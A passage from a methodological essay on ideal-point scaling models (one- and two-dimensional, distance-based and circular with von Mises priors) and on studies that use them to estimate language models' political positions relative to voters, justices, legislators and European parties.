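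This seems sensible for legislators whose politics are well known, but the threshold adjusts to any misfit, whatever its cause. If a language model's unexpected answers come from a second political dimension, or from a habit of picking the first option, the adjustments would accommodate those answers too, and the analyst would lose the best evidence that the straight-line model was wrong. Other modifications change the response function itself so that it can peak in the middle.

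### Adding dimensions

In two dimensions a respondent has two coordinates, and each item has a discrimination for each:

P(yes) = G(μ + α₁β₁ + α₂β₂)

An item now divides the plane with a straight line. People on one side probably say yes and people on the other probably say no. The item's two discriminations set the line's direction. A purely economic item might have α₂ = 0, so only the economic coordinate affects the probability of a yes.

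Suppose an analyst asks ten economic and ten social questions, all with μ = 0 and a discrimination of 1.5. One respondent gives the left-wing answer to every economic question and the right-wing answer to every social one. Another gives five left-wing and five right-wing answers on each topic. On a line with equal discriminations, only the total number of left-wing answers matters, so both respondents, with ten out of twenty, get the same position.

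| | Economic answers on the left | Social answers on the left | Position on a line | Position in a plane (economic, social) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left on economics, right on social issues | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 | −1.2, 1.2 |
| Evenly split on both | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0 | 0, 0 |

The positions in the last column are the most probable ones under the standard normal prior. As Gerrish and Blei note, two lawmakers at the same point on a line must have the same probability of voting for every bill. For both respondents here, that probability is one half on all twenty questions, so the line model gives either set of answers about a one-in-a-million chance. In the plane, the chance of the first respondent's answers rises to almost one half. The second respondent's answers are no easier to predict, because they have no pattern along the second dimension.

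The equal discriminations in this example are plausible if most of the other respondents hold economic and social views that go together, as Democratic and Republican politicians mostly do. If the two topics were unrelated among the other respondents, a one-dimensional model might mainly measure whichever topic divided them more sharply and give the other topic's items discriminations near zero. The first respondent would then land on the far left or the far right, depending on which topic that was. The same twenty answers could therefore produce any of three positions, depending on how the other respondents answered.

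With more dimensions, there are more ways to change the estimates without changing the model's predictions. The analyst can rotate the whole plane, for example, so the axes have no meaning until restrictions fix them. A plane requires six restrictions, such as the two coordinates of each of three respondents. A model with d dimensions requires d(d + 1) restrictions, or d + 1 fixed respondents. Even then, a label such as "economic" is the analyst's interpretation, added after reading the items.

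The number of unknowns also grows with the number of dimensions. With n respondents, m items and d dimensions, there are nd + m(d + 1) unknowns. For the 1997–98 Senate, a second dimension adds 634 unknowns, but there are tens of thousands of votes to estimate them from. Twenty language models answering 60 questions supply only 1,200 answers. One dimension requires 140 unknowns, two require 220 and three require 300, which leaves only four answers per unknown.

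The term "centrist" also becomes less precise with more than one dimension. Someone is always in the middle of a line, but in a plane there is usually no respondent or point that is the median in every direction. Susan Collins's position as the median senator, for instance, depends on placing senators along one dimension.

A two-dimensional model could in principle fit items on which both ends of the spectrum oppose the middle, because if the respondents lie along an arc, a straight line can separate the two ends from the centre. But adding a second dimension doesn't necessarily correct the left-right ranking. When Yu and Rodríguez added one for the 2019 House, the four members of the Squad moved by at most 16 places along the main dimension and stayed among the apparent moderates.

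### Choosing the number of dimensions

The theory of voting behind the model doesn't specify the number of dimensions. Analysts usually fit one, then two, then three, and stop when the improvement becomes small.

One common measure of fit is the proportional reduction in error. On a 60–40 vote, guessing that everyone sides with the majority produces 40 errors. A model that makes 10 errors has removed three quarters of them. Calculating this proportion over all the votes together gives a score between 0 and 1, and the analyst can see how much each new dimension raises it.

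Another approach, which Luque and Sosa trace to Jackman (2001), in *Analysis of Roll Call Data via Bayesian Simulation*, is to count the items whose discriminations are indistinguishable from zero. Many such items suggest that one dimension is too few, and reading them may show what the missing dimension is about. Luque and Sosa report that studies using this check found one dimension sufficient for the Argentine lower house of 1989–2003 and the Colombian Senate of 2010–14.

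The count needs care because an item that nearly everyone supports will also have an uncertain discrimination. Of the 66 votes that failed to separate members in Clinton and colleagues' House data, only two were closer than 60–40. Those 66 votes are therefore weak evidence for a second dimension, much weaker than 66 evenly divided votes with no left-right pattern would be.

Combined results can also hide patterns within particular subjects. *The Dimensionality of Congressional Voting Reconsidered* found that votes from an entire Congress look one-dimensional, but that votes on most major bills and policy areas, analysed separately, do not. A questionnaire that asks only two or three questions on each of many topics could similarly make models' political positions look simpler than they are.

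### When two parties make many issues look like one

A one-dimensional model may also fit well for reasons that have little to do with how people's views are organised. Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks (2014), in *Polarization and Ideology*, tested this on simulated legislatures whose true number of dimensions they knew. Each legislature had 101 members in two parties. The members' preferences varied on one to twenty separate issues, and the parties differed systematically on no more than four. The members voted, with some error, on randomly generated proposals, and the researchers ran NOMINATE on 525 of the votes. They did this 3,600 times with different settings.

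The method worked well when the parties had the same average views, since a one-dimensional model then fitted well only if there really were very few dimensions. But when the parties moved apart on a few issues, one dimension fitted well however many there really were, and legislatures with fifteen independent issues became hard to distinguish from those with one. This happened at a level of polarisation matching that of the US Senate of 1959–60, perhaps the least polarised since the Second World War.

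These simulations included no party discipline. Polarised preferences on a few issues were enough to produce the result, because the gap between the parties was much larger than the disagreements within them. Party discipline can also produce it. Aldrich and colleagues cite Frances Lee's argument that any vote on which the parties take opposing sides will fall on the main dimension, even if it has no ideological content. They also cite research on the Confederate Congress, which had no strong parties and whose votes lacked the usual stable, low-dimensional structure. We therefore can't tell from a good fit on the full voting record whether it comes from party discipline, a shared left-right ideology or polarisation on a few issues.

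Clinton and colleagues roughly measured the party component in the 1997–98 Senate by estimating the shift between Democrats and Republicans at the same position. The shift was clearly different from zero on 93 of 277 close votes. They avoid calling it party pressure, since lobbying aimed at one party would have the same effect. They also had to assume no shift on lopsided votes, because otherwise a party effect on every vote would be indistinguishable from a difference in positions. An analyst who wanted to allow for language models reading certain questions differently from people would likewise have to assume that both read some other questions the same way, and the data couldn't prove that assumption.

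Aldrich and colleagues suggest analysing each party separately as a simpler check. In their simulations, this recovered roughly the right number of dimensions even under heavy polarisation. For the Senate from 1945 to 2010, the full voting record looks increasingly one-dimensional, but the records within each party show no such trend. That pattern fits a Senate in which the parties moved apart while the issues stayed as complicated as before. The check isn't a formal test, and Aldrich and colleagues say that the number of dimensions remains a judgement.

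If a table contains answers from American partisans and language models, the main dimension will largely be whatever divides Democrats from Republicans. An analyst can easily adapt the check to this case by fitting the language models alone, or the Democrats alone, and seeing whether one dimension still predicts their answers. If it doesn't, a language model's position on the line fitted to both groups shows fairly well which party it resembles but summarizes its views poorly.

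### A legislature where one line is not enough

In *Issue-Specific Polarization and Cohesion in a Multi-Party Legislature*, Lee, Kim and Jin (2026) fitted two standard one-dimensional models, NOMINATE and a Bayesian model, to votes in the South Korean National Assembly of 2004–08, which had two large parties and several smaller ones. NOMINATE placed the social democratic Democratic Labor Party on the far left and the liberal Uri Party near the centre. The Bayesian model placed the Uri Party furthest left, with the Democratic Labor Party to its right. For the US House of 1999–2000, the two methods had given almost identical results. Lee, Kim and Jin attribute the difference in the Korean results to coalitions that change from issue to issue.

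They then turned to a model based on ordinary distances. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Euclidean Ideal Point Estimation From Roll-Call Data via Distance-Based Bipartite Network Models*, had objected that the standard models' utilities don't behave like distances. With points at 0, 1 and 2, for instance, the squared distance from end to end is 4, while the two steps along the way add up to only 2. In their alternative, each bill has a single position, and

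log-odds of yes = a + b − γd

where d is the distance between the legislator and the bill, γ sets how much distance matters, b is the bill's general popularity and a is the legislator's general tendency to vote yes. That last term could be useful for language models that tend to agree with whatever statement they see. The standard model has no equivalent.

Lee, Kim and Jin fitted this model with one to six dimensions and compared the results on several criteria that balance fit against complexity. Lower scores are better on the two shown here. WAIC estimates how well a model would predict new votes, and BIC (the Bayesian information criterion) penalizes each extra parameter more heavily.

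| Dimensions | WAIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39,482.6 | 56,844.9 |
| 2 | 36,680.2 | 62,896.2 |
| 3 | 36,454.1 | 71,283.6 |
| 4 | 36,203.4 | 79,888.9 |
| 5 | 35,924.8 | 88,506.0 |
| 6 | 35,731.4 | 97,144.4 |

WAIC falls by 2,802 when a second dimension is added, and by only 193 to 279 with each further dimension. By WAIC alone the best model has six dimensions, and by BIC alone it has one. Lee, Kim and Jin chose two, after which WAIC improves much less. Their conclusions about particular issues were much the same with two to six dimensions but different with one, which is a better argument for two than either the WAIC or the BIC values.

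In the distance model, the probability of a yes vote peaks at the bill's position, so even the one-dimensional version allows response functions that the standard line model rules out. The drop of 2,802 therefore doesn't measure how badly the standard model would fit the Korean votes. Even with its extra flexibility, the distance model needed a second dimension to fit them.

### Predicting answers the model hasn't seen

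A more direct test is to hide some of the answers, fit the model to the rest and see how well it predicts the hidden ones. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) did this with Community Notes, the system on X in which users write corrections to posts and rate one another's notes as helpful or not. X publishes a note only if raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. It identifies these raters by placing all raters and notes on a single line, using a model that multiplies a rater's position by a note's, much as the ideal-point model multiplies β by α.

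Andreou and Sirivianos held out 2 percent of 55.7 million ratings, which run from 0 (unhelpful) to 1 (helpful), to test their model's predictions. The typical prediction error was 0.3771 with no political dimension, 0.3085 with one and 0.2899 with two. A third dimension barely reduced it further, to 0.2892. They interpret the main dimension as left versus right and the other as trust in institutions.

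They also shuffled the ratings at random, which destroyed any real pattern, and fitted two dimensions again. The second dimension still accounted for half of the variance in the notes' positions but did not improve the predictions, so a dimension's share of the variance is not evidence that the dimension exists.

Andreou and Sirivianos also tested whether the second dimension reflected the raters' outlook or merely the subject of the notes. They estimated raters' positions without any notes on Covid or Ukraine, then used those positions to predict ratings on these two topics. The second dimension reduced the error by 0.064 for Covid and 0.070 for Ukraine, more than the first dimension did. So raters do carry some second outlook from topic to topic. It is less certain that this outlook is trust in institutions, because the second dimension in this test did not closely match either of the original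 two.

The single line makes some divisive notes look uncontroversial. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, X published 71.5 percent of those that were also neutral on the second dimension, but only 11.7 percent of those furthest from neutral. On one line, the notes furthest from neutral appear weakly divisive and not very helpful. In two dimensions, raters at one end of the second dimension do find them helpful. These notes resemble the respondent whose strong left-wing views on economics and right-wing views on social issues cancelled out. Adding a second dimension wouldn't automatically get them published, though, because their general helpfulness scores are low in both versions of the model.

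The same test can work for a table of language models, but near-copies make it too easy to pass. If the analyst hides one model's answer but keeps the answer of a compressed version of that model, a dimension that only identifies the family will predict the hidden answer very well. Hiding the whole family's answers to that question prevents this, because an extra dimension can then improve the prediction only if the answers of unrelated models or people link that question to others.

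## What line and plane models have found about language models

Most studies that place language models on a political line or plane put them left of centre. Their estimates of how far left vary, and the same model can rank among the most liberal on one scale and the most conservative on another. Some of this variation comes from which questions the studies ask, and some from whose answers they use to set the scale.

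### Estimating a space and projecting into one

A true ideal-point model estimates parameters for respondents and items together, so any language models in the data help determine the main dimension. In projection, the analyst instead estimates the space from people's answers alone, then places the language models in it.

The usual tool for projection is principal components analysis, which finds the weighted sum of answers that varies most from person to person. A language model's position on this main component is

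position = Σ wⱼ(xⱼ − mⱼ)

where xⱼ is the model's answer to question j, mⱼ is people's average answer and wⱼ is the weight learned from people. The language models don't affect the weights.

The drawback is that the formula returns a position for any set of answers, even one that no person would give. Principal components analysis also has no response function, so it doesn't estimate how likely each answer is, and the basic version can't handle missing answers. As in the standard line model, a question that the far left and far right answer the same way, against the center, has little effect on a left-right component.

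### Language models as their own anchors

A line fitted without human respondents needs some other reference. For *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, the researchers created one by training one copy each of ChatGPT 3.5 and Llama 3.2 1B, a very small Meta model, on American liberal views, and another copy of each on conservative views. With the two originals, this gave six models. Each responded in free text to 105 statements about economic and social policy, 105 times per statement. Another language model sorted the replies into four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer".

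The analysis has two stages. The first covers only whether the language model took a position. It fits the two-parameter model from educational testing, counting a refusal as a yes, so a language model's place on this scale is its general tendency to refuse. The second stage drops the refusals and places the remaining answers on a left-right line. It estimates a threshold between each pair of neighbouring answers, so the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" can be larger for one statement than for another.

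| Share of replies that were refusals | Original | Liberal copy | Conservative copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 92.55% | 0.42% | 1.66% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.02% | 3.54% | 12.56% |

The researchers conclude that off-the-shelf models are far less ideological than earlier studies claimed. The refusal rates support only the narrower claim that ChatGPT 3.5 mostly avoided taking sides when it could answer freely. In a typical run, it took a side on only about eight of the 105 statements, and its left-right position depends entirely on those answers. Both off-the-shelf models fell between their liberal and conservative copies, but that range is wide, and an ordinary Democrat and an ordinary Republican might well fall within it too.

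Refusing and leaning should be treated as separate behaviours because, as *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) points out, a model can give perfectly stable answers and still refuse many rewordings of the same question. But modelling refusal in a separate first stage doesn't recover the missing answers. If a model refuses mainly where it would have leaned left, the second stage still places it too close to the centre.

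The small number of respondents is a bigger problem. The researchers collected 630 rows to meet a rule of thumb of at least five respondents per item, but those rows are repeated runs of six models, so the effective number of respondents is much closer to six. A statement's estimated discrimination mostly reflects how well it separates the liberal copies from the conservative ones, and a different set of training texts could have produced a different line.

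Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, fitted a two-dimensional item response model to the answers of only two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They gave each language model 126 political questions under nine prompts, which combined three roles (none, liberal or conservative) with three kinds of argument (none, liberal or conservative). They chose an item response model over principal components because it can skip refusals. The estimated positions varied most when the language models played a conservative or read conservative arguments. Llama often refused in those conditions, while Gemma usually answered.

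They also ran a factor analysis, a method related to principal components, to check how many dimensions the answers had. For Gemma, the first factor accounted for 58 percent of the variance. Eight factors accounted for all of it, which would happen whatever the model's politics, because nine rows can't vary in more than eight independent ways. The large first factor probably reflects the instruction to play a liberal or a conservative, which is the main difference between the rows.

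The best evidence for this model comes from a test on legislative votes, in which Kabir and colleagues compared its results with DW-NOMINATE. With no legislators fixed, the first dimension matched well and the second was unreliable. Fixing a liberal at −2 and a conservative at 2 stabilized only the first dimension. Also fixing a third legislator at 0 on the first dimension and 2 on the second stabilized both. *Mapping LLM Ideology with Multidimensional IRT*, a project page for the same model, reports a correlation of 0.98 with DW-NOMINATE on the first dimension.

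That result is strong evidence that the software can recover a known map from legislators' votes, but much weaker evidence about the language models' coordinates. No legislator answered the 126 questions, so there is no basis for equating a position of −2 in the language models' plane with −2 in Congress.

### When language matters more than the model

In a preliminary draft, *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu used a wider range of models and also included people. They put 260 questions from the World Values Survey to GPT-4.1 mini, DeepSeek Chat v3, Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Maverick in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, asking each question 300 times per model and language.

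A model's answers had a similar distribution in all three languages on most questions, but shifted substantially on a minority. These shifts were larger between English and Chinese than between the two forms of Chinese. Han and Liu mapped the twelve combinations of model and language by how similar their answers were, and the combinations clustered more by language than by model.

They then fitted a one-dimensional graded item response model, which handles answers with several ordered levels:

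P(answer at level k or higher) = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − bₖ))

Each question has one discrimination parameter, a, and a threshold, bₖ, for each level. Researchers used the line to measure how far the language models moved in response to short persuasive texts. Conservative texts had the most effect in English and little effect in simplified Chinese, where some models shifted slightly the other way. Liberal texts had the most effect in simplified Chinese and the least in English. An experiment run in only one language could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about which kind of persuasion works on a model.

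To compare the language models with people, Han and Liu added about 6,800 survey respondents from the United States, Taiwan and mainland China and fitted two dimensions. The models again differed more by language than by developer, and people were well apart from them on both dimensions. The gap on the second dimension isn't surprising, because Han and Liu included that dimension to absorb systematic differences between people and AI. The gap on the first could be political, or the models could be using the answer scales differently from people.

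It is also unclear how political the first dimension is. The World Values Survey covers happiness and social trust as well as policy, and one of the 260 questions asks what Amnesty International does. A reader would need to see which questions have high discrimination before calling the dimension ideological. The simplified Chinese version omits some sensitive questions that the survey did not ask in mainland China, so positions in that language depend on a somewhat different set of questions.

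Another assumption is that each question works the same way in every language. If a translation makes a statement sound milder, more respondents will agree with it, and a model that uses the same thresholds for every language will estimate a change in their politics where there may be none. A fixed scoring key has the same weakness. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, applies one set of Political Compass weights to answers in three languages. With an item response model, the analyst can at least let a few thresholds differ by language and see whether the positions change.

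### Language models among voters, justices and legislators

The three scales that Aldahoul and colleagues built have real people on them, but the people have very different amounts of influence on each.

The voter scale comes from a principal components analysis of answers to 46 policy questions by 60,000 survey respondents and 41 language models. Because there are so few language models, they barely affect the weights, and they are in effect placed on a scale built almost entirely from the respondents' answers. The main component accounts for 32 percent of the variation. Strong Democrats average about −3 and strong Republicans about +4.2. Every language model has a negative score. The most liberal ones are well to the left of the average strong Democrat, and the most conservative are only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat.

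The Supreme Court scale is a true ideal-point model. It is Bayesian and one-dimensional, with Antonin Scalia as the conservative anchor and Ruth Bader Ginsburg as the liberal anchor. Every language model falls to the left of John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy. But the table has 40 language models and only 16 justices, of whom at most nine voted on any one case, and 305 of the 1,749 cases have no individual justices' votes. The language models therefore strongly influence what the line measures. This may be why it puts Neil Gorsuch closer to the centre than Kennedy, who for years often cast the deciding vote. I would put little weight on a language model's exact distance from any justice on this line.

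For Congress, Aldahoul and colleagues used W-NOMINATE, a version of NOMINATE, to place 1,327 legislators and 42 language models in two dimensions. On the first dimension, the language models spread across nearly the whole gap between the parties. They interpret the second dimension as showing that the language models are more liberal on civil rights than most Democrats, but their description of it contradicts itself. It puts conservative attitudes at the positive end, then places most language models well above the Republicans and calls them liberal. Until someone resolves this contradiction, only the first dimension is worth interpreting.

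The three scales also rank the models differently. GLM 5 Turbo is one of the most conservative language models when it votes on bills and one of the most liberal when it answers as a voter. Phi 3.5 MoE is the reverse. Llama 3.2 1B is among the most liberal on both bills and court cases, but it is the only model whose answers changed a lot when the researchers shuffled the options, so its extreme position may have little to do with politics.

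Random-looking votes could explain some of the moderation too. Aldahoul and colleagues scored each language model's vote as +1 if it matched most Republicans and −1 if it matched most Democrats, then calculated the variance, v. With this scoring, the share of votes on the more common side is

(1 + √(1 − v)) / 2

The median variance was 0.99 for court cases and 0.66 for bills, and the paper describes both as essentially an even split. That is right for the cases, where 0.99 means about 55 percent against 45, but 0.66 means about 79 against 21, which isn't close to even. The paper attributes the scatter to the text of the bills and cases, which rarely makes clear which side is the conservative one. A model that can't identify that side will look moderate even if it has firm views on the underlying issue.

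### Whether a moderate score hides extreme views

Aldahoul and colleagues offer another explanation for the moderate scores: strongly partisan positions on different issues cancel out. If that were generally true, language models should hold many positions on the far right as well as the far left. In Aldahoul and colleagues' own survey, however, about half of the positions across all combinations of model and issue are more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3 percent are more conservative than the average strong Republican's.

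The variance of the survey answers supports the same conclusion. The average language model's variance is 0.60, which corresponds to about 38 of the 46 answers on the same side. Strong partisans average 0.61, and the median voter is at 0.79, or about 34 answers on the same side. In its survey answers, a typical language model therefore resembles a fairly consistent strong Democrat rather than a moderate whose extreme views cancel out. Because its overall survey score isn't moderate, the survey can't show that cancellation causes the moderate scores on bills and court cases.

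In some models, liberal and conservative positions on different issues do cancel out. Mistral Large, for example, takes liberal positions on healthcare, immigration and abortion but a strongly conservative one on policing. Most models are to the left of strong Democrats on healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare, but between strong Democrats and strong Republicans on gun control, immigration and taxes.

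Grok is a clearer example in ordinary conversation. Aldahoul and colleagues replayed political questions that real users had asked ChatGPT through five newer models, and three other language models judged the replies. In the 883 conversations with complete judgments, 64 to 80 percent of each newer model's replies counted as neutral. Mistral Large 3's share of liberal replies was 23.5 percentage points higher than its share of conservative ones. For Grok 4.1 Fast, the difference was only 7.1 points, but 20.4 percent of its replies were liberal and 13.4 percent conservative. It leaned liberal on criminal justice and conservative on surveillance and war. The judges agreed with one another only modestly, so these percentages are rough.

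The survey scale also gives some evidence about where the lean comes from. The researchers projected two versions each of Qwen, Falcon and Llama onto the line, one from before and one from after the training that turns a raw text predictor into a chatbot. On the 2022 survey, the chatbot versions were 3.4, 2.9 and 1.0 points further left, respectively, and all three ended up near the average strong Democrat. They also answered more consistently. The raw versions gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers, so they may have landed near the center partly because they had no stable leaning. The researchers dropped a fourth raw model because it always picked the first option.

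### Projecting models into European party systems

American data allow comparison with only two parties. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026) used 2,701 motions from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain. It tested language models that are now old and mostly small, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and several open models with seven to nine billion parameters. Each model voted for or against each motion, with the option to abstain on the Spanish ones.

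Chen and colleagues placed the models with a supervised projection. Political scientists have rated European parties on two scales, one for economic left and right and one running from green and libertarian to traditional and authoritarian. A method called partial least squares finds weights that turn a party's votes into its expert ratings, and the same weights then turn a language model's votes into a position. When they left out one party at a time and predicted its ratings using weights fitted to the others, the predictions explained 81 to 97 percent of the variation in the ratings.

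This check shows that the method works for parties, which vote in fairly stable blocs. A language model may not vote that way. A model that voted at random would probably land near the middle, as on the Political Compass.

In the Dutch results, the language models score about 4 to 6 on economics and 5 to 6 on cultural issues, on expert scales from 0 to 10, while the progressive parties score about 1 to 2 on culture. Chen and colleagues describe the models in all three countries as centre-left and liberal-progressive, but the Dutch cultural scores are close to the midpoint. The models still agreed most often with left-wing parties and least often with the far right. Both results can be true if the models vote with the left somewhat more often than with the right, without following either closely.

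A tendency to vote yes could also affect the positions. In Spain, the language models lie along a very straight diagonal line. Because the projection is linear, models that differed only in how often they voted yes would form such a line.

When Chen and colleagues attributed the same motions to different parties, most models supported them less if the named party was on the right. The position estimates come from motions with no party named, so they exclude this effect.

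### A questionnaire and a ballot

Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, compared two ways of measuring the same models' positions in Swiss politics. The first was Smartvote, a questionnaire that candidates fill in so voters can find a match. Barmettler dropped eight budget questions, ran a principal components analysis on how 184 members of parliament answered the other 67, and projected 66 language models into the resulting plane. Its two components accounted for 66.8 percent of the variation among the politicians.

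All 66 models landed in a small area on the centre-left. Chinese models didn't differ noticeably from Western ones, nor did open models from closed ones. Barmettler filled in missing answers with the neutral midpoint, which could have pulled models towards the centre, but other fill-in values gave the same result.

On average, the models were closest in the plane to the Green Liberals and the Centre party. Yet their answers agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens, who are further left. Part of the explanation may be the agreement score, which averages the squared difference between the model's answer, a, and each party member's answer, pᵢ. This average splits into two parts:

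average of (a − pᵢ)² = (a − p̄)² + variance of the pᵢ

where p̄ is the party's average answer. A divided party loses points for its divisions, however close its average is to the model. The projection has the opposite weakness, since it ignores any disagreement that doesn't show up in the two components. The questionnaire therefore supports "left of centre" more firmly than it supports a match with any one party.

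The second instrument was a set of 48 referendums held from 2021 to 2026. Nine leading models were asked to read a short official summary of each proposal and vote yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote on nearly all of them in German, which left eight models. Barmettler compared their votes with the parties' official recommendations, without estimating a space.

The eight models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the Centre on the questionnaire, but 22 points less on the referendums. A model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict which side it favoured in the referendums, although eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

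Barmettler interprets the results to mean that language models endorse progressive principles but become cautious when they face a concrete proposal. A simpler explanation fits two of the eight models, which is that they vote no on most proposals. Grok voted yes on only 3 of the 48, and Mistral on 8. Grok rejected 91 percent of the proposals where yes was the progressive position and 94 percent of those where it was the conservative one, so its agreement with a party mostly measures how often that party recommends a no.

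GPT-5.4's votes matched the actual result in 47 of the 48 referendums, so it may have learned the results from its training data. A model that reproduces the results agrees with each party exactly as often as that party was on the winning side, so it will look centrist if the centre parties usually win. This contradicts Barmettler's argument that even perfect memory of the results wouldn't explain the shift to the centre, because it doesn't determine which party a model agrees with. Barmettler found no significant drop in accuracy on referendums held after a model's release, but the two models with reported figures, Command A and Llama, had only eight such votes each.

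The shift probably reflects how these models vote. It is weaker evidence that they hold centrist views, because either a preference for the status quo or a memory of past results could produce much of it.

The referendums also complicate the finding that language matters more than the model, because the effect of language differed greatly between models. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 97.9 percent of the proposals, while Mistral did so on only 50 percent. Mistral answered yes 17 percent of the time in German and 82 percent in Romansh, though it refused 42 percent of the Romansh questions.

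### How large the lean is

| Study and items | How it placed the language models | Where they landed |
|---|---|---|
| *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, 105 statements | item response model, six language models only | between their liberal and conservative copies, with many refusals |
| Aldahoul and colleagues, 46 survey questions | principal components, almost entirely from voters | from left of strong Democrats to about weak Democrats |
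| Aldahoul and colleagues, 1,749 court cases | item response model, fitted jointly with justices | left of Roberts and Kennedy |
| Aldahoul and colleagues, 1,221 bills | W-NOMINATE, fitted jointly with legislators | mostly between the parties |
| Chen and colleagues, 2,701 Dutch motions | regression on expert ratings of parties | near the middle of both scales |
| Barmettler, 67 policy questions | principal components, from politicians only | centre-left |
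| Barmettler, 48 referendums | agreement with parties, no estimated space | most often closest to the centre parties |

The left-of-centre lean is clearest when language models answer opinion questions and are placed on a scale built from people's responses. Its size depends on who those people are. The models look like strong Democrats in the American study and centre-left in the Swiss one, but their behaviour could be the same in both, because the studies use different questions and the two countries' parties divide over different issues.

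Fixed-key tests show the same direction of lean but can't establish its size. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave 26 models three online political tests and report that 96.3 percent fell in the libertarian-left quarter of the Political Compass. That quarter includes both mild and extreme positions, and the result doesn't show where voters would fall. The economic scores from the three tests agreed closely, with correlations above 0.9. The compass's social score, which is supposed to measure authoritarianism, correlated at only 0.03 with another test's authority score but at 0.72 with that test's score for cultural progressivism.

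The lean becomes smaller or disappears when language models vote on bills, motions and referendums. The models may really be more moderate about concrete proposals, but they may also misread the proposals or favour yes or no regardless of content. Any of these would move their estimated positions closer to the centre. Checking how well a model's estimated position predicts its votes would help separate these explanations.

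Even a language model with coherent politics could be misplaced on these scales if it rejected proposals for not going far enough, as members of the Squad did in the votes that made them look moderate.

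## The circular model and its von Mises priors

A line model can't place the far left and the far right well when they reject the same bill for opposite reasons, but a circle can put them next to each other. The idea goes back at least to Herbert Weisberg's 1974 article *Dimensionland*. In a passage that Yu and Rodríguez quote, Weisberg expected circular shapes where "extremists of the left and right coalesce for particular purposes". Micozzi and Saiegh (2013), in *The Radex Structure of Political Conflict*, repeat Weisberg's point that a circle is a one-dimensional arrangement inside a two-dimensional space. One angle is therefore enough to locate a respondent.

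Yu and Rodríguez turned this idea into an ideal-point model that gives a probability for every answer and a posterior for every position. It keeps the line model's theory of choice but measures distance differently.

### Distances around a circle

The ideal point β, the yes position ψ and the no position ζ are all angles between −π and π radians, or −180° and 180°. Zero is at the top of the circle, where the political centre usually goes, and 180° and −180° are the same point at the bottom. The distance between two angles is the geodesic distance, the smaller of the two ways round:

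ρ(a, b) = arccos(cos(a − b))

From 170° to −170° is therefore 20°, where a line would make it 340. As on the line, the respondent compares two squared distances and adds a random disturbance. The advantage of yes over no, before the disturbance, is

e = ρ(ζ, β)² − ρ(ψ, β)²

The response function is always monotonic on a line, but on a circle it has to reverse direction, because a respondent who keeps moving one way eventually returns to the start. The difference e rises steadily from the point opposite ψ to the point opposite ζ, then falls over the rest of the circle.

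The respondent most likely to say yes is therefore the one directly opposite the no position, who may be far from the yes position. If yes is at 20° and no is at −20°, a respondent at 160° is the most likely to say yes. The line model has the same odd property.

### The link function and κ

No two points on the circle are more than π apart, so e always lies between −π² and π². A normal disturbance would spill over those limits. Yu and Rodríguez use a symmetric beta distribution, stretched to fit the range, whose density at z is proportional to

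[(π² + z)(π² − z)]^(κ − 1)

The probability of a yes is G(e), where G is the cumulative version of this density. Each item has its own κ, which measures precision. The variance of the disturbance is π⁴/(2κ + 1), so a large κ means that positions determine the answers almost completely. When κ is large, the curve is close to a normal one with the same variance. (The published formula for this limit omits a factor of one half in the exponent, but the variance given beside it is right.)

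At κ = 1 the density is flat, and the probability becomes simple enough to work out by hand:

P(yes) = 1/2 + e / (2π²)

Take an item with its yes position at 0° and its no position at 180°. The distances are |β| and π − |β|, so

P(yes) = 1/2 + [(π − |β|)² − β²] / (2π²) = 1 − |β|/π

For a second item, put yes at −90° and no at 90°. Between those two angles,

P(yes) = 1/2 − β/π

and beyond them the probability turns back towards one half, which it reaches at the bottom of the circle.

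| Respondent | Yes at 0°, no at 180° | Yes at −90°, no at 90° |
|---|---|---|
| −120° | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| −80° | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 80° | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 120° | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Support for the first item peaks in the centre and falls off equally on both sides. A line model has no curve of that shape. The second item is an ordinary partisan one, which the left supports and the right opposes. It is the first item turned by 90°, so the circular model needs no extra components for ends-against-the-middle items.

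The precision κ matters as much as the positions. If the first item had κ = 100, the respondents at ±80° would say yes with probability 0.94 instead of 0.56, while those at ±120° would almost never say yes. If no respondent is beyond 80°, the same pair of positions can describe a nearly unanimous vote or one with many rebels at both ends, depending on κ. Yu and Rodríguez consider it essential to estimate κ separately for each item, partly because unanimous votes would otherwise be hard to fit.

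### The von Mises distribution

A normal prior makes no sense for an angle, because its tails run on past 180°. The usual replacement is the von Mises distribution, with density

p(z) = exp{ω cos(z − τ)} / (2π I₀(ω))

Here τ is the mean direction and ω is the concentration. The modified Bessel function I₀ only makes the total probability equal one. The density is highest at τ and lowest directly opposite, and the ratio of highest to lowest is e^(2ω), where e is now the base of natural logarithms. This ratio is about 7 when ω = 1 and about 400 when ω = 3.

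At ω = 0 the cosine term is zero, so every angle is equally likely. When ω is large, nearly all the probability lies close to τ. For a small distance x from τ, the cosine is roughly 1 − x²/2, so the density is approximately normal with variance 1/ω. At ω = 10 the standard deviation is about 18°.

Yu and Rodríguez use uniform priors for ψ and ζ because a bill's outcomes could be anywhere on the circle. Ideal points have a von Mises prior centred on zero, with a single concentration ω estimated from the data. ω has an exponential prior with a mean of 10. Averaged over possible values of ω, the von Mises prior places about 95 percent of ideal points within 90° of zero. The κ values share an exponential prior whose mean is also estimated.

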